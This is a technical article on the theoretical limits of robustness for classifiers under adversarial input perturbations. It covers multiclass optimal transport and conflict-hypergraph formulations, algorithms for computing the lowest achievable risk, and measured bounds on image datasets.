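Refusing altered inputs may also carry a penalty. A spam filter can set a doubtful message aside for a person to read, but a driverless car that can't classify a road mark still has to steer. Suppose the penalty is c for each refusal that the attacker forces, and 1 for an error or the refusal of an unaltered input. The refusing classifier described above incurs the full penalty of 1 on input 3, and the attacker can force it to refuse 2, 4, 6 and 8. Its average penalty is (1 + 4c)/8, which is the lowest possible for c up to ½. At c = ½ this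 equals 3/8, the same as for always answering. Above that, the classifier should never refuse, because a guess between two tied classes is wrong only half the time and so has an average penalty of ½.

In practice, the designer does not know the distributions but must still decide how readily a classifier should abstain. Balcan and co-authors, in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020), describe earlier defences that trained a separate "null" class for adversarial examples or rejected inputs on which the classifier had low confidence. They observe that there was little theory to explain why these defences seemed to work. Their own approach uses data to choose an algorithm's adjustable parameters, with theoretical guarantees for the resulting trade-off between accuracy and abstention.

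## Three or more classes

With two classes, pairing up conflicting inputs gives the lowest possible adversarial risk, and some deterministic classifier always attains it. With three classes, neither is always true.

Suppose three equally likely points, each from a different class, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the attacker can move each point by up to ε = 1 in Euclidean distance. Two corners conflict if the side is at most 2. To bring all three points together, the attacker needs a place within 1 of every corner. The best place is the centre, which is the side divided by √3 from each corner, so the side must be at most √3, or about 1.73.

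### When any two corners can meet, but not all three

If the side is 1.9, a deterministic classifier can protect at most one corner, because protecting two would require two different answers at the midpoint between them. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 2/3, and a classifier that always gives the same answer has exactly this risk.

A randomised classifier can do better. Wherever two classes can reach, it predicts each with probability ½, and wherever only one class can reach, it predicts that class. No place is within reach of all three, so a point from any corner is classified correctly with probability at least ½, and the risk is ½.

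No classifier can improve on this accuracy of ½. The attacker can send half of each corner's mass to each of the two nearest midpoints, so that every midpoint receives 1/6 of all the data from each of two classes. A classifier can then label at most 1/6 of all the data correctly at each of the three midpoints, or ½ in total.

The gain comes from choosing at random between two deterministic classifiers. With the classes numbered 1, 2 and 3, the first classifier answers 1 where classes 1 and 2 meet, 2 where classes 2 and 3 meet, and 3 where classes 3 and 1 meet. The second answers with the other class in each of these places. Each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 100%, because the attacker can defeat it from any corner by moving towards one of the two neighbours. But the direction that defeats one classifier fails against the other. If a coin toss decides which classifier to use,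 the attacker has to pick a direction before the toss and succeeds only half the time.

This can't happen with two classes because all inputs then lie on a single scale, unlike with three classes, and the same attack is best against every deterministic classifier in the mixture.

The gain from randomizing disappears if the attacker can see the result of the coin toss before altering the input. It shrinks if the attacker can submit the same altered input repeatedly and the classifier tosses a new coin each time.

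### When all three corners can meet

If the side is 1.7, the attacker can move all three corners to the centre. A classifier chooses among the three classes there with probabilities that add up to 1, so it gets at most 1/3 of the data right. R* is therefore 2/3.

Looking only at pairs of corners would miss this, because the chances of a correct answer on any two conflicting corners add up to at most 1. A chance of ½ on every corner meets that limit and gives a risk of ½.

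| Side of the triangle | Corners that can meet | Lowest risk of a deterministic classifier | R* | Bound from pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | any two | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1.7 | all three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) solves the three-point problem for any class frequencies. If the attacker can move all three points to the same place, the best classifier always predicts the most common class. If the attacker can bring only pairs together, the answer depends on whether one class makes up more than half of the data.

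Suppose the three classes make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the data. As shares of all the data, the attacker can merge 25% from class 1 with 25% from class 2, 15% from class 1 with 15% from class 3, and 10% from class 2 with 10% from class 3. All the data is then merged in equal amounts from two classes, so R* is again 50%, while the best deterministic classifier has a risk of 60%.

When three classes have frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, the two smaller classes together can't match all of the largest one. R* is 40%, which is the error rate of always answering "class 1". The attacker should merge the smaller classes only with class 1, because merging them with each other would leave more of class 1 unmatched.

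### Packing the classes under one measure

García Trillos and colleagues describe the general problem from the attacker's side in two equivalent ways. One of them is a generalised barycentre problem:

B* = min { λ(X) + Σ C(μᵢ, μ̃ᵢ) }, subject to λ ≥ μ̃ᵢ for every class i.

Here X is the space of inputs, μᵢ is the distribution of class i weighted by its frequency, and μ̃ᵢ is the same class after the attack. C(μᵢ, μ̃ᵢ) is the cost of transporting μᵢ to μ̃ᵢ, which is zero or infinite under a distance budget, as before. The measure λ must have at least as much mass as each μ̃ᵢ in every part of X, and λ(X) is its total mass. The attacker chooses λ and all the μ̃ᵢ. The lowest adversarial risk is R* = 1 − B*.

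To see why, suppose the attacker has already moved the classes. The best classifier picks the class with the most mass at each input, so its accuracy is the sum of these largest masses. The smallest λ that covers every moved class equals the largest class mass at each input, so its total mass is also the best classifier's accuracy. The attacker wants to make this total as low as possible. Classes at the same place share the same part of λ, so the attacker can lower the total by moving classes onto the same inputs.

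For the triangle with side 1.9, the best λ has a mass of 1/6 at each midpoint, or 1/2 in total. For side 1.7, it has a single mass of 1/3 at the centre.

The ordinary Wasserstein barycentre problem is to find the distribution onto which several given distributions can move at the lowest total cost. In this version, λ can have any total mass, and each class needs to fill only part of it.

### Grouping inputs from any subset of classes

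The other formulation generalises pairing. Suppose the attack leaves masses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 from three classes at the same place. We can cut these masses into layers. The first layer takes 0.1 from all three classes, the second takes 0.2 from the two larger ones, and the third takes the remaining 0.1 from the largest. The layer sizes add up to 0.4, which is the mass that λ must have there. Doing this at every place divides the attack into groups, each with equal amounts of mass from some subset of the classes.

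Let A be any non-empty set of classes, and let π_A describe the groups formed from exactly those classes. It is a measure on tuples that contain one input x_i from each class i in A. The cost c_A of a tuple is the lowest total cost of moving its members to one common place,

c_A = inf Σ c(x_i, x′), with the sum over the classes i in A and the infimum over all places x′.

For a distance budget, this is 0 if some x′ lies within ε of every member, and infinite otherwise. The multimarginal transport problem is then

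B* = min Σ ∫ (1 + c_A) dπ_A,

where the sum runs over all sets A, and for every class i the parts of the groups that come from class i must add up to μᵢ. A plan in ordinary transport has two marginals, while a group here can involve up to K classes, where K is the number of classes in the problem.

Because of the 1 in the formula, each group counts once, however many classes it contains. A classifier can be right about only one member of each group. With a distance budget, R* is therefore the largest possible sum of |A| − 1 times the mass of π_A, where |A| is the number of classes in A. With two classes, only pairs contribute, and R* is the largest conflicting mass the attacker can pair, as before.

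Larger groups aren't always better for the attacker. One example consists of the triangle with side 1.7 and three added points, one directly outwards from each corner at a distance of 1.9. Each added point belongs to a different class from its corner, and all six points are equally likely. If the attacker groups the three corners, the outer points are left ungrouped and a classifier gets two of the six points wrong. If the attacker pairs each corner with its outer point, every classifier gets at least three wrong. A classifier that always gets the outer points right and allows errors at the corners gets exactly three wrong, so R* = ½.

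García Trillos and colleagues also write the problem as a single plan over tuples with K slots, which is closer to the usual form of multimarginal transport. Each slot holds either a labelled input or a blank, so tuples with blanks can represent smaller groups. The cost of a tuple is the value of B* for a data set containing only its inputs, each with weight 1/K. All slots have the same distribution, half data and half blanks, and the minimum cost of a plan is B*/2.

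The attacker therefore never has to consider more than K inputs at once. It is enough to know how to attack every set of up to K inputs, then choose how to group the data. For a finite data set, the attacker needs only finitely many meeting places, at most one for each possible group. But the number of possible groups can be huge, about a billion for three classes with 1,000 examples each.

### Reading the classifier off the dual

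The dual problem describes the classifier's side. Each class i has a potential g_i, and the aim is to

maximise Σ ∫ g_i dμᵢ, subject to Σ g_i(x_i) ≤ 1 + c_A for every set of classes A and every choice of one input from each class in A, where the constraint sums over the classes in A.

With a distance budget, g_i(x) is the chance of a correct answer that the classifier guarantees on an input x of class i, whatever the attacker does. (Some feasible potentials are negative, but replacing negative values with 0 never makes the solution worse.) If the attacker can move a group of inputs to the same point, their guarantees add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities add up to 1 at that point. If the inputs can't meet, c_A is infinite and there is no constraint. The goal is to maximise the accuracy that the classifier can guarantee, and García Trillos and colleagues prove that its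 highest value equals B*, provided that closed balls of finite radius are compact, as they are in ordinary Euclidean space.

Given the best potentials, the robust classifier names class i at an altered input x̃ with probability

f_i(x̃) = max { 0, sup [ g_i(x) − c(x, x̃) ] },

where the supremum is over all original inputs x of class i. With a distance budget, this is the largest guarantee of any class i input that the attacker could have moved to x̃, or 0 if there is none. The classifier therefore keeps every guarantee. The probabilities add up to at most 1, because inputs that can all reach x̃ form a group that can meet. If they add up to less than 1, the classifier can give the remainder to any class. (In an earlier published version of this formula, the probabilities could be negative, which García Trillos and colleagues later corrected.)

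For the triangle with side 1.9, the best potential is ½ at every corner. At points that two classes can reach, the formula gives each of them a probability of ½. At points near a corner that only one class can reach, it gives that class ½ and leaves the other half unassigned. The randomised classifier described earlier gives this half to the same class, but this doesn't affect the adversarial risk.

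*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends both formulations to other losses, including cross-entropy.

### The conflict hypergraph

For a finite data set, all of this reduces to a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) derives it from a conflict hypergraph. A hypergraph is a graph whose edges, called hyperedges, can contain any number of points. Here the points are the labelled examples. A set of examples forms a hyperedge if they all belong to different classes and the attacker can turn them all into the same input. Each example also forms a hyperedge by itself.

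Let p_v be the probability of example v, and let q_v be the chance of a correct answer that the classifier guarantees on it. Then

1 − R* = max Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over the examples in each hyperedge.

As with two classes, the attacker's options needn't be defined by a distance, but here they must include leaving each example alone.

For the triangle with side 1.9, the binding constraints are q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1 and q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1. Adding them gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 3/2, and since each corner has probability 1/3, the accuracy is at most 1/2. With side 1.7, an additional hyperedge contains all three corners. Its constraint is q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, so the accuracy is at most 1/3. Leaving out hyperedges with more than two examples makes the programme smaller and still gives a valid lower bound on R*.

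The dual linear programme gives the attack. It assigns a weight z_e to each hyperedge e and minimises the total weight, subject to the weights of the hyperedges containing each example v adding up to at least p_v, the example's probability. If these weights add up to exactly p_v, the attacker moves v to the meeting place of hyperedge e with probability z_e/p_v. For side 1.9, each pair has weight 1/6, and for side 1.7, the only nonzero weight is 1/3, on the triple. If the weights for some example add up to more than its probability in an optimal solution, the attacker can reduce every optimal classifier's chance of classifying that example correctly to zero.

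The programme also gives an upper bound on R*. If the attacker can merge at most m classes in one place, giving every example a 1/m chance of being classified correctly satisfies all the constraints, so R* ≤ 1 − 1/m. R* can therefore exceed ½ only if the attacker can merge at least three classes. With ten equally common classes, R* can reach 90%.

### How much randomising helps

A deterministic classifier protects an example either completely or not at all, so each q_v must be 0 or 1. It can protect any set of examples in which no two conflict. Larger hyperedges add no further restriction, because every pair within them already conflicts, so the best deterministic classifier has the same risk for both triangles. Finding that classifier can also be much harder computationally. Dai and colleagues note that finding the most probable set of examples without conflicts is NP-hard in general, so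 no efficient method is known for all cases.

With two classes, every conflict links an example of one class to an example of the other, so every ring of conflicts (a chain that returns to its starting point) contains an even number of examples. By König's theorem, the linear programme then has a solution in which every q_v is 0 or 1. The same is true for any number of classes if no ring contains an odd number of examples, the smallest such ring being a triangle.

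Longer odd rings can matter too, for instance under an ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can move each input anywhere within a box, and boxes with parallel sides all share a point if every two of them overlap. The attacker can therefore move any three mutually conflicting inputs to the same point, so the situation at side 1.9 can't arise. Randomising can still help when five inputs form a ring. In one example with ε = 1, class 1 is at (−2, 1) and (1, 3), class 2 is at (−1, 3) and (2, 1), and class 3 is at (0, 0), with all five points equally likely. Each point conflicts with exactly two others, and together they form a ring. A deterministic classifier can protect only two of the points, for a risk of 3/5, while a randomised one can guarantee each point a ½ chance of being classified correctly, which lowers the risk to ½.

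We can also bound the gain from randomising. In the best randomised classifier for K classes, the two classes that contribute most to its guaranteed accuracy together contribute at least 2/K of it. By the two-class result, some deterministic classifier does at least as well on these two classes alone. The best deterministic accuracy is therefore at least 2/K of the best randomised accuracy.

The bound is exact for K equally likely points, one per class, that are all 1.9 apart, which is possible in K − 1 dimensions. The attacker can move any two of these points to the same place, but not any three. The best randomised classifier therefore has an accuracy of ½, while the best deterministic one can protect only one point, giving an accuracy of 1/K. With ten classes, these accuracies are 50% and 10%.

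Randomising the classifier may help much less on real data. On two standard image datasets, Dai and colleagues compare a lower bound on the risk of any classifier, randomised or deterministic, with an upper bound on the risk of the best deterministic one. The bounds nearly coincide at small attack budgets, so Dai and colleagues expect little difference between randomised and deterministic classifiers at those budgets.

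Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. This holds in the game they define, but the two-class result and the triangle with side 1.7 show that it does not hold for R* as used here.

Pinot and colleagues also report that their randomised defence reaches 55% accuracy under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. This gain may come from flaws in the individual networks. Suppose there are two classes, class 0 lies at 0, and ε = 1. One classifier wrongly answers "class 1" at −1, and another does so at 1. The attacker can always defeat either of them on class 0, but succeeds only half the time if a coin toss decides between them. A deterministic classifier that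 answers "class 1" only where both of them do has neither flaw, so randomising helps here only because we limited the choice to the two flawed classifiers.

### When an optimal classifier exists

For a finite data set, the linear programme always has a solution, and the potentials turn that solution into a classifier that attains R*. With three or more classes, this classifier may have to be randomised, as it does for the triangle with side 1.9.

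For continuous distributions, García Trillos and colleagues don't claim that the best potentials always exist. Even when they exist, the formula for f_i may give a non-measurable function, because the 0–∞ cost jumps at distance ε. The existence of an optimal classifier therefore needs a separate proof. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) credits García Trillos and co-authors with this proof for many classes.

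Some of this work assumes an attacker who can move each input by less than ε instead of at most ε, so the attacker's reach is an open ball instead of a closed one. Open balls make the risk easier to define. The set of inputs from which the attacker can reach a given region is a union of open balls, so it is open and always has a probability, however irregular the region.

*On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) shows that the choice between open and closed balls affects R* at no more than countably many budgets. An attacker with a closed ball of radius ε is at least as strong as one with an open ball of radius ε, and no stronger than one with any larger open ball. The closed-ball R* at ε therefore lies between the open-ball R* at ε and the open-ball R* at any larger budget. The open-ball R* never decreases as the budget grows, so it can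 jump at no more than countably many budgets. At every other budget, the two versions of R* are equal, and any classifier that is optimal against closed balls is also optimal against open ones.

For the triangle with side 1.9, the jumps are at ε = 0.95, where pairs of corners can first meet, and at ε ≈ 1.10, where all three can. At exactly 0.95, R* is ½ for closed balls and 0 for open ones. A classifier that tosses a coin throughout a narrow band around each midpoint is then optimal against closed balls but not against open ones, where its risk is still ½.

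## Algorithms that compute the lowest error from data

The formulas for R* require the class distributions, but we usually have only a labelled dataset. If we treat the dataset as the distribution and give each example a weight, finding R* becomes a finite problem that a computer can solve.

### Two classes

For two classes and equally weighted examples, the pairing argument translates directly into an algorithm.

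```
Input: class 0 points x_1 ... x_m, class 1 points z_1 ... z_n, budget ε
1. Compute every distance d(x_i, z_j). Join x_i and z_j if it is at most 2ε.
2. Find a maximum matching M: as many joined pairs as possible,
   with no point in more than one pair.
3. Output R* = (number of pairs in M) / (m + n).
4. Let K be the unpaired class 1 points and T the empty set.
   Repeat until nothing changes:
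     add to T every class 0 point joined to a point in K
     add to K the partner of every point in T
5. Give up the points in T and the class 1 points outside K.
```

Steps 4 and 5 follow the alternating chains from König's theorem to find a smallest set of inputs that a classifier must get wrong under attack. We can compute the distances once and use them for every budget ε. Increasing ε only adds joins, so we can keep the old matching and look for ways to extend it.

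Bhagoji and colleagues ran this calculation on 2,000 images from each class. They used the same costs that define D_ε and a SciPy routine for the assignment problem, which pairs two equally large groups at the lowest total cost. Such routines accept any costs and can need on the order of n³ steps. Dohmatob gives a running time of order k·min(m, n)·√max(m, n) for matching, where k is the average number of conflicts per point. With 2,000 points per class and k = 100, that is about nine million steps, compared with eight billion for n³.

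If the points have different weights, we need a maximum flow instead. Each point can send or receive at most its own weight, and flow can pass only between conflicting points. The largest total flow is R*, and the minimum cut shows which points to give up. This matters even when the classes are equally common, if one has more sample points than the other. Suppose there is one class 0 point and two class 1 points, and the class 0 point conflicts with both. Splitting its weight between them pairs all the weight, so R* = ½. Dohmatob's matching algorithm pairs only one of the class 1 points and would give 3/8.

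### Finding the groups that can merge

With three or more classes, we also need to know which larger groups of inputs the attacker can move to the same point. The attacker can do this for a group only if it can do it for every subgroup, so we can list these groups one size at a time, starting with the smallest.

```
Input: labelled points v with weights p_v, budget ε, largest group size L
1. List every single point as a group.
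2. For k = 2 ... L:
     for every listed group of k - 1 points and every point of a new class:
       if some place is within ε of all k points, list the enlarged group
3. Choose weights w(g) ≥ 0 for the listed groups to minimise Σ w(g),
   so that the groups containing each point v have total weight p_v.
4. Output 1 - Σ w(g).
```

If L is the number of classes K, the output is exactly R* for the dataset.

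The test in step 2 depends on which distance is used. Under an ℓ∞ budget, if every pair of inputs in a group conflicts, the whole group can be moved to a single point, so it is enough to check that no two members differ by more than 2ε in any coordinate.

Under a Euclidean budget, we need the radius of the smallest ball that contains the group. For three points whose triangle has an angle of 90° or more, this is half the longest side. For any other triangle with sides a, b and c, it is abc/(4 × area). For larger groups, we need an iterative method. Penka (2024), in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, used a software package for this step and found it much slower for colour images, which have 3,072 coordinates, than for points in the plane. Most of this slowdown should be avoidable, because the radius depends only on the distances between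 the members, which we need to compute only once.

Under a Euclidean budget, checking groups only pair by pair would add groups that the attacker can't merge. If groups of all sizes are included, the output would be an upper bound on R*. For the equilateral triangle with side 1.9 and ε = 1, it would be 1/2 if groups were checked correctly, but 2/3 with the pairwise check.

### Why the list explodes

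A group contains at most one point from each class, so K classes of n points each have (n + 1)^K − 1 possible groups. Ten classes of 100 points each have more than 10²⁰ possible groups.

Most of these groups can't merge when the budget is small, but the number of groups that can merge increases very fast. If a ball of radius ε contains five points from each of ten classes, the attacker can merge any of the 6¹⁰ − 1 (about 60 million) groups within it. We can leave out groups contained in larger ones if we let the weights in step 3 add up to at least p_v instead of exactly p_v, but this still leaves 5¹⁰ groups, almost ten million.

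Penka measured the growth on 1,000 points drawn from ten overlapping Gaussian classes in the plane, using a four-core processor.

| Budget ε | Groups that can merge | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 3,676 | 0.08 s |
| 0.16 | 73,130 | 0.8 s |
| 0.22 | 874,413 | 9 s |
| 0.28 | 9,657,249 | 107 s |

The linear programme has one variable per group, so its size grows at the same rate. *Adversarial Robustness in Classification via the Lens of Optimal Transport* (Kim, 2023) puts the worst-case time for solving it to within δ at order K²n^K (log 1/δ)². *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) gives a much higher figure, roughly the cube of the number of groups, or 100³⁰ for ten classes of 100 points. By either estimate, the full problem is practical only if few groups can merge.

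### Leaving out the large groups

The simplest remedy is to let the attacker merge at most L inputs at once, where L is small, such as 2 or 3. All classes stay in the problem. A restricted attacker can't force more error than an unrestricted one, so the output is a lower bound on R*.

García Trillos and colleagues bound how much this truncation loses. Suppose the best unrestricted attack uses a group of k > L points with weight w. We can replace it with all its subgroups of size L, sharing the weight evenly. Each subgroup covers only L points instead of k, so their total weight has to be kw/L. The output therefore falls by at most

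Σ (k/L − 1) × (total weight of the groups of size k), summed over all k > L.

For the triangle with side 1.7, the best attack is one group of three with weight 1/3. With L = 2, the bound on the loss is ½ × 1/3 = 1/6, and the output falls by exactly that much, from 2/3 to ½.

We can't evaluate this bound without knowing the unrestricted solution, but the same argument gives an upper bound on R* that we can compute. If R_L is the truncated output and no group larger than M can merge, then for M ≥ L

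R* ≤ 1 − (L/M)(1 − R_L).

For example, if L = 3, M = 4 and R_L = 20%, R* is between 20% and 40%.

García Trillos and colleagues tested truncation on two image datasets, with 100 images from each of ten classes. The results for L = 2 and L = 3 were nearly identical when the computed risk was below 30%. They also solved the full problem for 200 images in four classes, and pairs alone (L = 2) almost always gave the exact value in the same risk range.

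Truncation works less well when many classes overlap. Its output is at most 1 − 1/L, and for L = 2 or 3 this is well below the 90% that R* can reach with ten classes. Penka deliberately chose datasets for which truncation would considerably underestimate R*. Truncation also doesn't always make the linear programme fast enough. With L = 3, García Trillos and colleagues had to stop the programme at a time limit for the larger budgets.

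### The Sinkhorn method

The Sinkhorn method replaces the linear programme with a series of simple updates. It adds an entropy term, multiplied by a small number η, that rewards spreading the weight over many groups. The best weights then have the form

w(g) = exp[ (sum of the potentials of the points in g − 1) / η ].

Each point has only one potential, however many groups there are. García Trillos and colleagues start with all potentials at zero and compute the total weight of the groups containing each point. They pick the class whose totals are furthest from the required p_v, adjust its potentials so that its totals match p_v exactly, and repeat until the remaining discrepancy is small.

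The entropy term makes the output too low. Suppose two conflicting points each have weight ½, so that R* = 50%. The best attack merges them completely, but the entropy term leaves some of each point's weight unmerged, which gains the attacker nothing. The method gives 44.5% for η = 0.2 and 49.5% for η = 0.1. In the experiments of García Trillos and colleagues, the output was always below that of the linear programme. Truncation also lowers the output, so combining the two still gives a lower bound.

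This is only guaranteed if the weights add up correctly at every point. Kim notes that they generally don't after finitely many updates, so stopping there could give an estimate that is too high. García Trillos and colleagues add a rounding step that scales down the groups containing any overused point and assigns all missing weight to single points. The resulting attack stays within the budget, so its value is a true lower bound. They say that rounding hardly changes the risk and that we can skip it. Their theorem supports this, since it limits the change to L times the remaining discrepancy, or 0.3 percentage points for L = 3 and the discrepancy of 0.001 that they often use.

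The potentials also give an upper bound once the method has converged. No group then has a weight above 1, so by the formula for w(g) the potentials in each group add up to at most 1. This means they satisfy the constraints of the dual problem, so 1 − Σ p_v g_v, where g_v is the potential of point v, is at least as large as the exact value. For the two conflicting points, this bound is 58.1% with η = 0.2 and 53.5% with η = 0.1. It is an upper bound on R* itself only if the list includes every group that can merge.

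García Trillos and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets within δ of the truncated optimum in a number of steps of order L²K²·G·log(Kn)/δ², where G is the number of listed groups. For classes of equal size, the proof requires η to be at most δ/(4L log(Kn)). With ten classes of 100 points, L = 3 and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 0.0006, but they report numerical instability below 0.01. At η = 0.01, the theorem only guarantees a result within 0.83 of the truncated optimum, which is too loose to be useful, so the evidence for the algorithm's accuracy is experimental. On 600 synthetic points in six classes, the result at η = 0.1 was already close to the exact truncated value.

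The Sinkhorn method's main advantage is that it is faster at larger budgets. García Trillos and colleagues found it still practical at budgets where the linear programme was not. Kim's earlier version was no faster than the linear programme, because it computed a weight for every possible group up to size L, including groups that can't merge. Kim also values the potentials because they define an approximately robust classifier. A linear programme has a dual solution too, and Penka suggests building a classifier from it.

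### Growing the list only where it helps

The linear programme has an optimal solution that uses no more groups than there are data points, however long the full list of groups is, so 1,000 well-chosen groups are enough for 1,000 points. Penka's genetic column generation searches for these groups without limiting the size of each one.

The algorithm starts with single points only, which corresponds to no attack, and then repeats the following steps.

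1. Solve the linear programme for the current list.
2. Pick groups at random from those with positive weight.
3. Change each one by adding a point from a new class or swapping one point for another.
4. Add the changed group to the list if it can merge.

The output is a lower bound on R* at every stage, because a longer list only gives the attacker more options. The bound rises quickly at first, then more slowly as useful groups become harder to find, and it can stop rising before it reaches R*.

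On the 1,000 synthetic points, Penka ran the genetic search for at most 300 seconds per budget. Its relative error compared with the full list was below 1% at every budget. Penka also used 3,000 photographs from 30 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. At the largest budget for which Penka listed every group, groups contained up to 11 images. The search again came within 1% wherever Penka could check it, but it did not converge at larger budgets.

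The dual potentials can make the search more selective. A new group can improve the solution only if the potentials of its points add up to more than 1. If no group that can merge passes this test, the current output is exactly R*. If the largest such sum is s > 1, setting any negative potentials to 0 and then dividing all the potentials by s makes them satisfy every constraint, which gives an upper bound on R*. However, proving that no group has a larger sum can be as hard as the original problem.

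Penka uses this kind of test only for a different attacker, who has no fixed budget but incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance of each move. The algorithm also deletes unused groups whenever the list exceeds three times the number of data points. On the photographs, it converged in under 400 seconds when the penalty was high, but not when it was low. The resulting error is neither an upper nor a lower bound on R* at a given ε, because this attacker can move a few inputs very far.

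The table compares each output with R* for the dataset and gives the largest run in these experiments.

| Method | Output | Largest run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, two classes | exact | 4,000 images | order k·n^1.5 for n per class |
| Linear programme, all groups | exact | 3,000 images, 30 classes | about 45 minutes to list the groups |
| Linear programme, truncated | lower bound | 1,000 images, 10 classes | over the time limit at larger budgets |
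| Sinkhorn, rounded | lower bound | 1,000 images, 10 classes | much shorter than the linear programme at larger budgets |
| Sinkhorn, not rounded | estimate | as above | slightly less than with rounding |
| Genetic search | lower bound | 3,000 images, 30 classes | up to 300 s for 1,000 synthetic points |

### From the dataset to the distribution

An exact result for a dataset is still an estimate of R* for the distribution the data came from, and on average it is too low. The best classifier for the distribution has the same expected risk on a random sample as on the distribution, and the best classifier for that sample has a risk on the sample that is at least as low. For the same reason, using a smaller subsample lowers the estimate further on average.

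Dohmatob points out that the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate typically grows exponentially with the dimension. A valid lower bound needs far fewer. Replacing one of N examples changes the computed value by at most 1/N, so by McDiarmid's inequality the value exceeds its average by more than √(ln 20 / (2N)) at most 5% of the time. Subtracting this margin from the computed value gives a lower bound on R* for the distribution with 95% confidence. The margin is about 2 percentage points for 4,000 independent examples and 4 points for 1,000. No similar correction gives an upper bound, because the computed value can be far below R* when examples are sparse.

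## Measured limits on image datasets

Researchers have computed R* mainly for small images, using the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images have 28 × 28 grey pixels. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. These values run from 0 to 1, but image files store them in steps of 1/255, so ℓ∞ budgets are often written as fractions with denominator 255. A budget of 8/255, which is common for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to eight steps.

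Bhagoji and colleagues compared classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images of each class. In CIFAR-10, these classes are cats and horses. Pydi and Jog compared classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and added SVHN. They drew 5,000 images per class from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Both groups report similar results for other pairs of classes.

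| Data | Norm | Budget ε | R* for the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ℓ∞ | up to 40/255 | 0 | Pydi and Jog |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ℓ2 | 3 | 0 | Pydi and Jog |
| The same with heavy Gaussian noise | ℓ2 | 3 | at least 25% | Pydi and Jog |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, classes 3 and 7 | ℓ∞ | below 0.5 | 0 almost throughout | Bhagoji and colleagues |
| The same three datasets | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 50% | Bhagoji and colleagues |

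At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat a guess.

Under ℓ2 budgets, R* can be above zero even when the classes are easy to tell apart without an attack, as on MNIST, where a network classifies 99.9% of unaltered digits correctly. R* reaches 50% at a much larger ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the two greyscale datasets, and Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. Part of the difference may come from image size. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many coordinates as an MNIST image, which roughly doubles the ℓ2 distance between two images if the typical difference per coordinate stays the same.

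### Why the limit is zero at 8/255

At ε = 8/255, two images conflict only if each of their 3,072 colour values differs by at most 16 steps. The cats and dogs don't conflict even at 40/255, so every cat in the data differs from every dog by more than 80 steps in at least one value.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examined this separation across several image datasets. It measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the classes were separated at the budgets commonly used in robustness experiments. According to the paper, pictures of dogs that look like cats may well exist, but they mostly don't occur in these datasets.

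*OCCAM* (2024), a paper on running classifiers more efficiently, looked for identical images with different labels. It found none in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, 4 among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet and 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Such duplicates force errors at every budget, including zero, but at these rates they add at most about 0.02% to R*.

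The classifier that attains R* = 0 here assigns each known image's label to everything within ε of that image, so it is little more than a lookup table. It can't usefully classify a new photograph unless the photograph almost exactly matches a known one.

### The gap to trained networks

Bhagoji and colleagues compared R* with the error of adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current network and adjusts it to classify the attacked images correctly. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps that raise the network's loss and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the budget. Above a certain ℓ2 budget, training no longer converged.

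| Dataset | Network | Accuracy without an attack | Largest ℓ2 budget at which training converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | three-layer convolutional network | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | three-layer convolutional network | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 |

Below these budgets, the networks' error under attack was higher than R*. The gap grew with the budget and was largest on CIFAR-10. It may be larger than measured, because a stronger attack might cause errors that PGD did not.

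Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training fails because the attack pushes a large share of the data close to the decision boundary. But on CIFAR-10, conflicts between images are unlikely to explain the failure. Pydi and Jog found R* = 0 for cats and dogs at an ℓ2 budget of 3, twice the budget at which training stopped converging for cats and horses. Since other pairs of classes behave similarly, there was very probably a classifier with no errors on the training images that training didn't find.

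Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2020, which still leaves a large gap between the network's error under attack and R*. Training methods have improved since then, but where R* is zero for the data, the gap is the network's entire error rate under attack.

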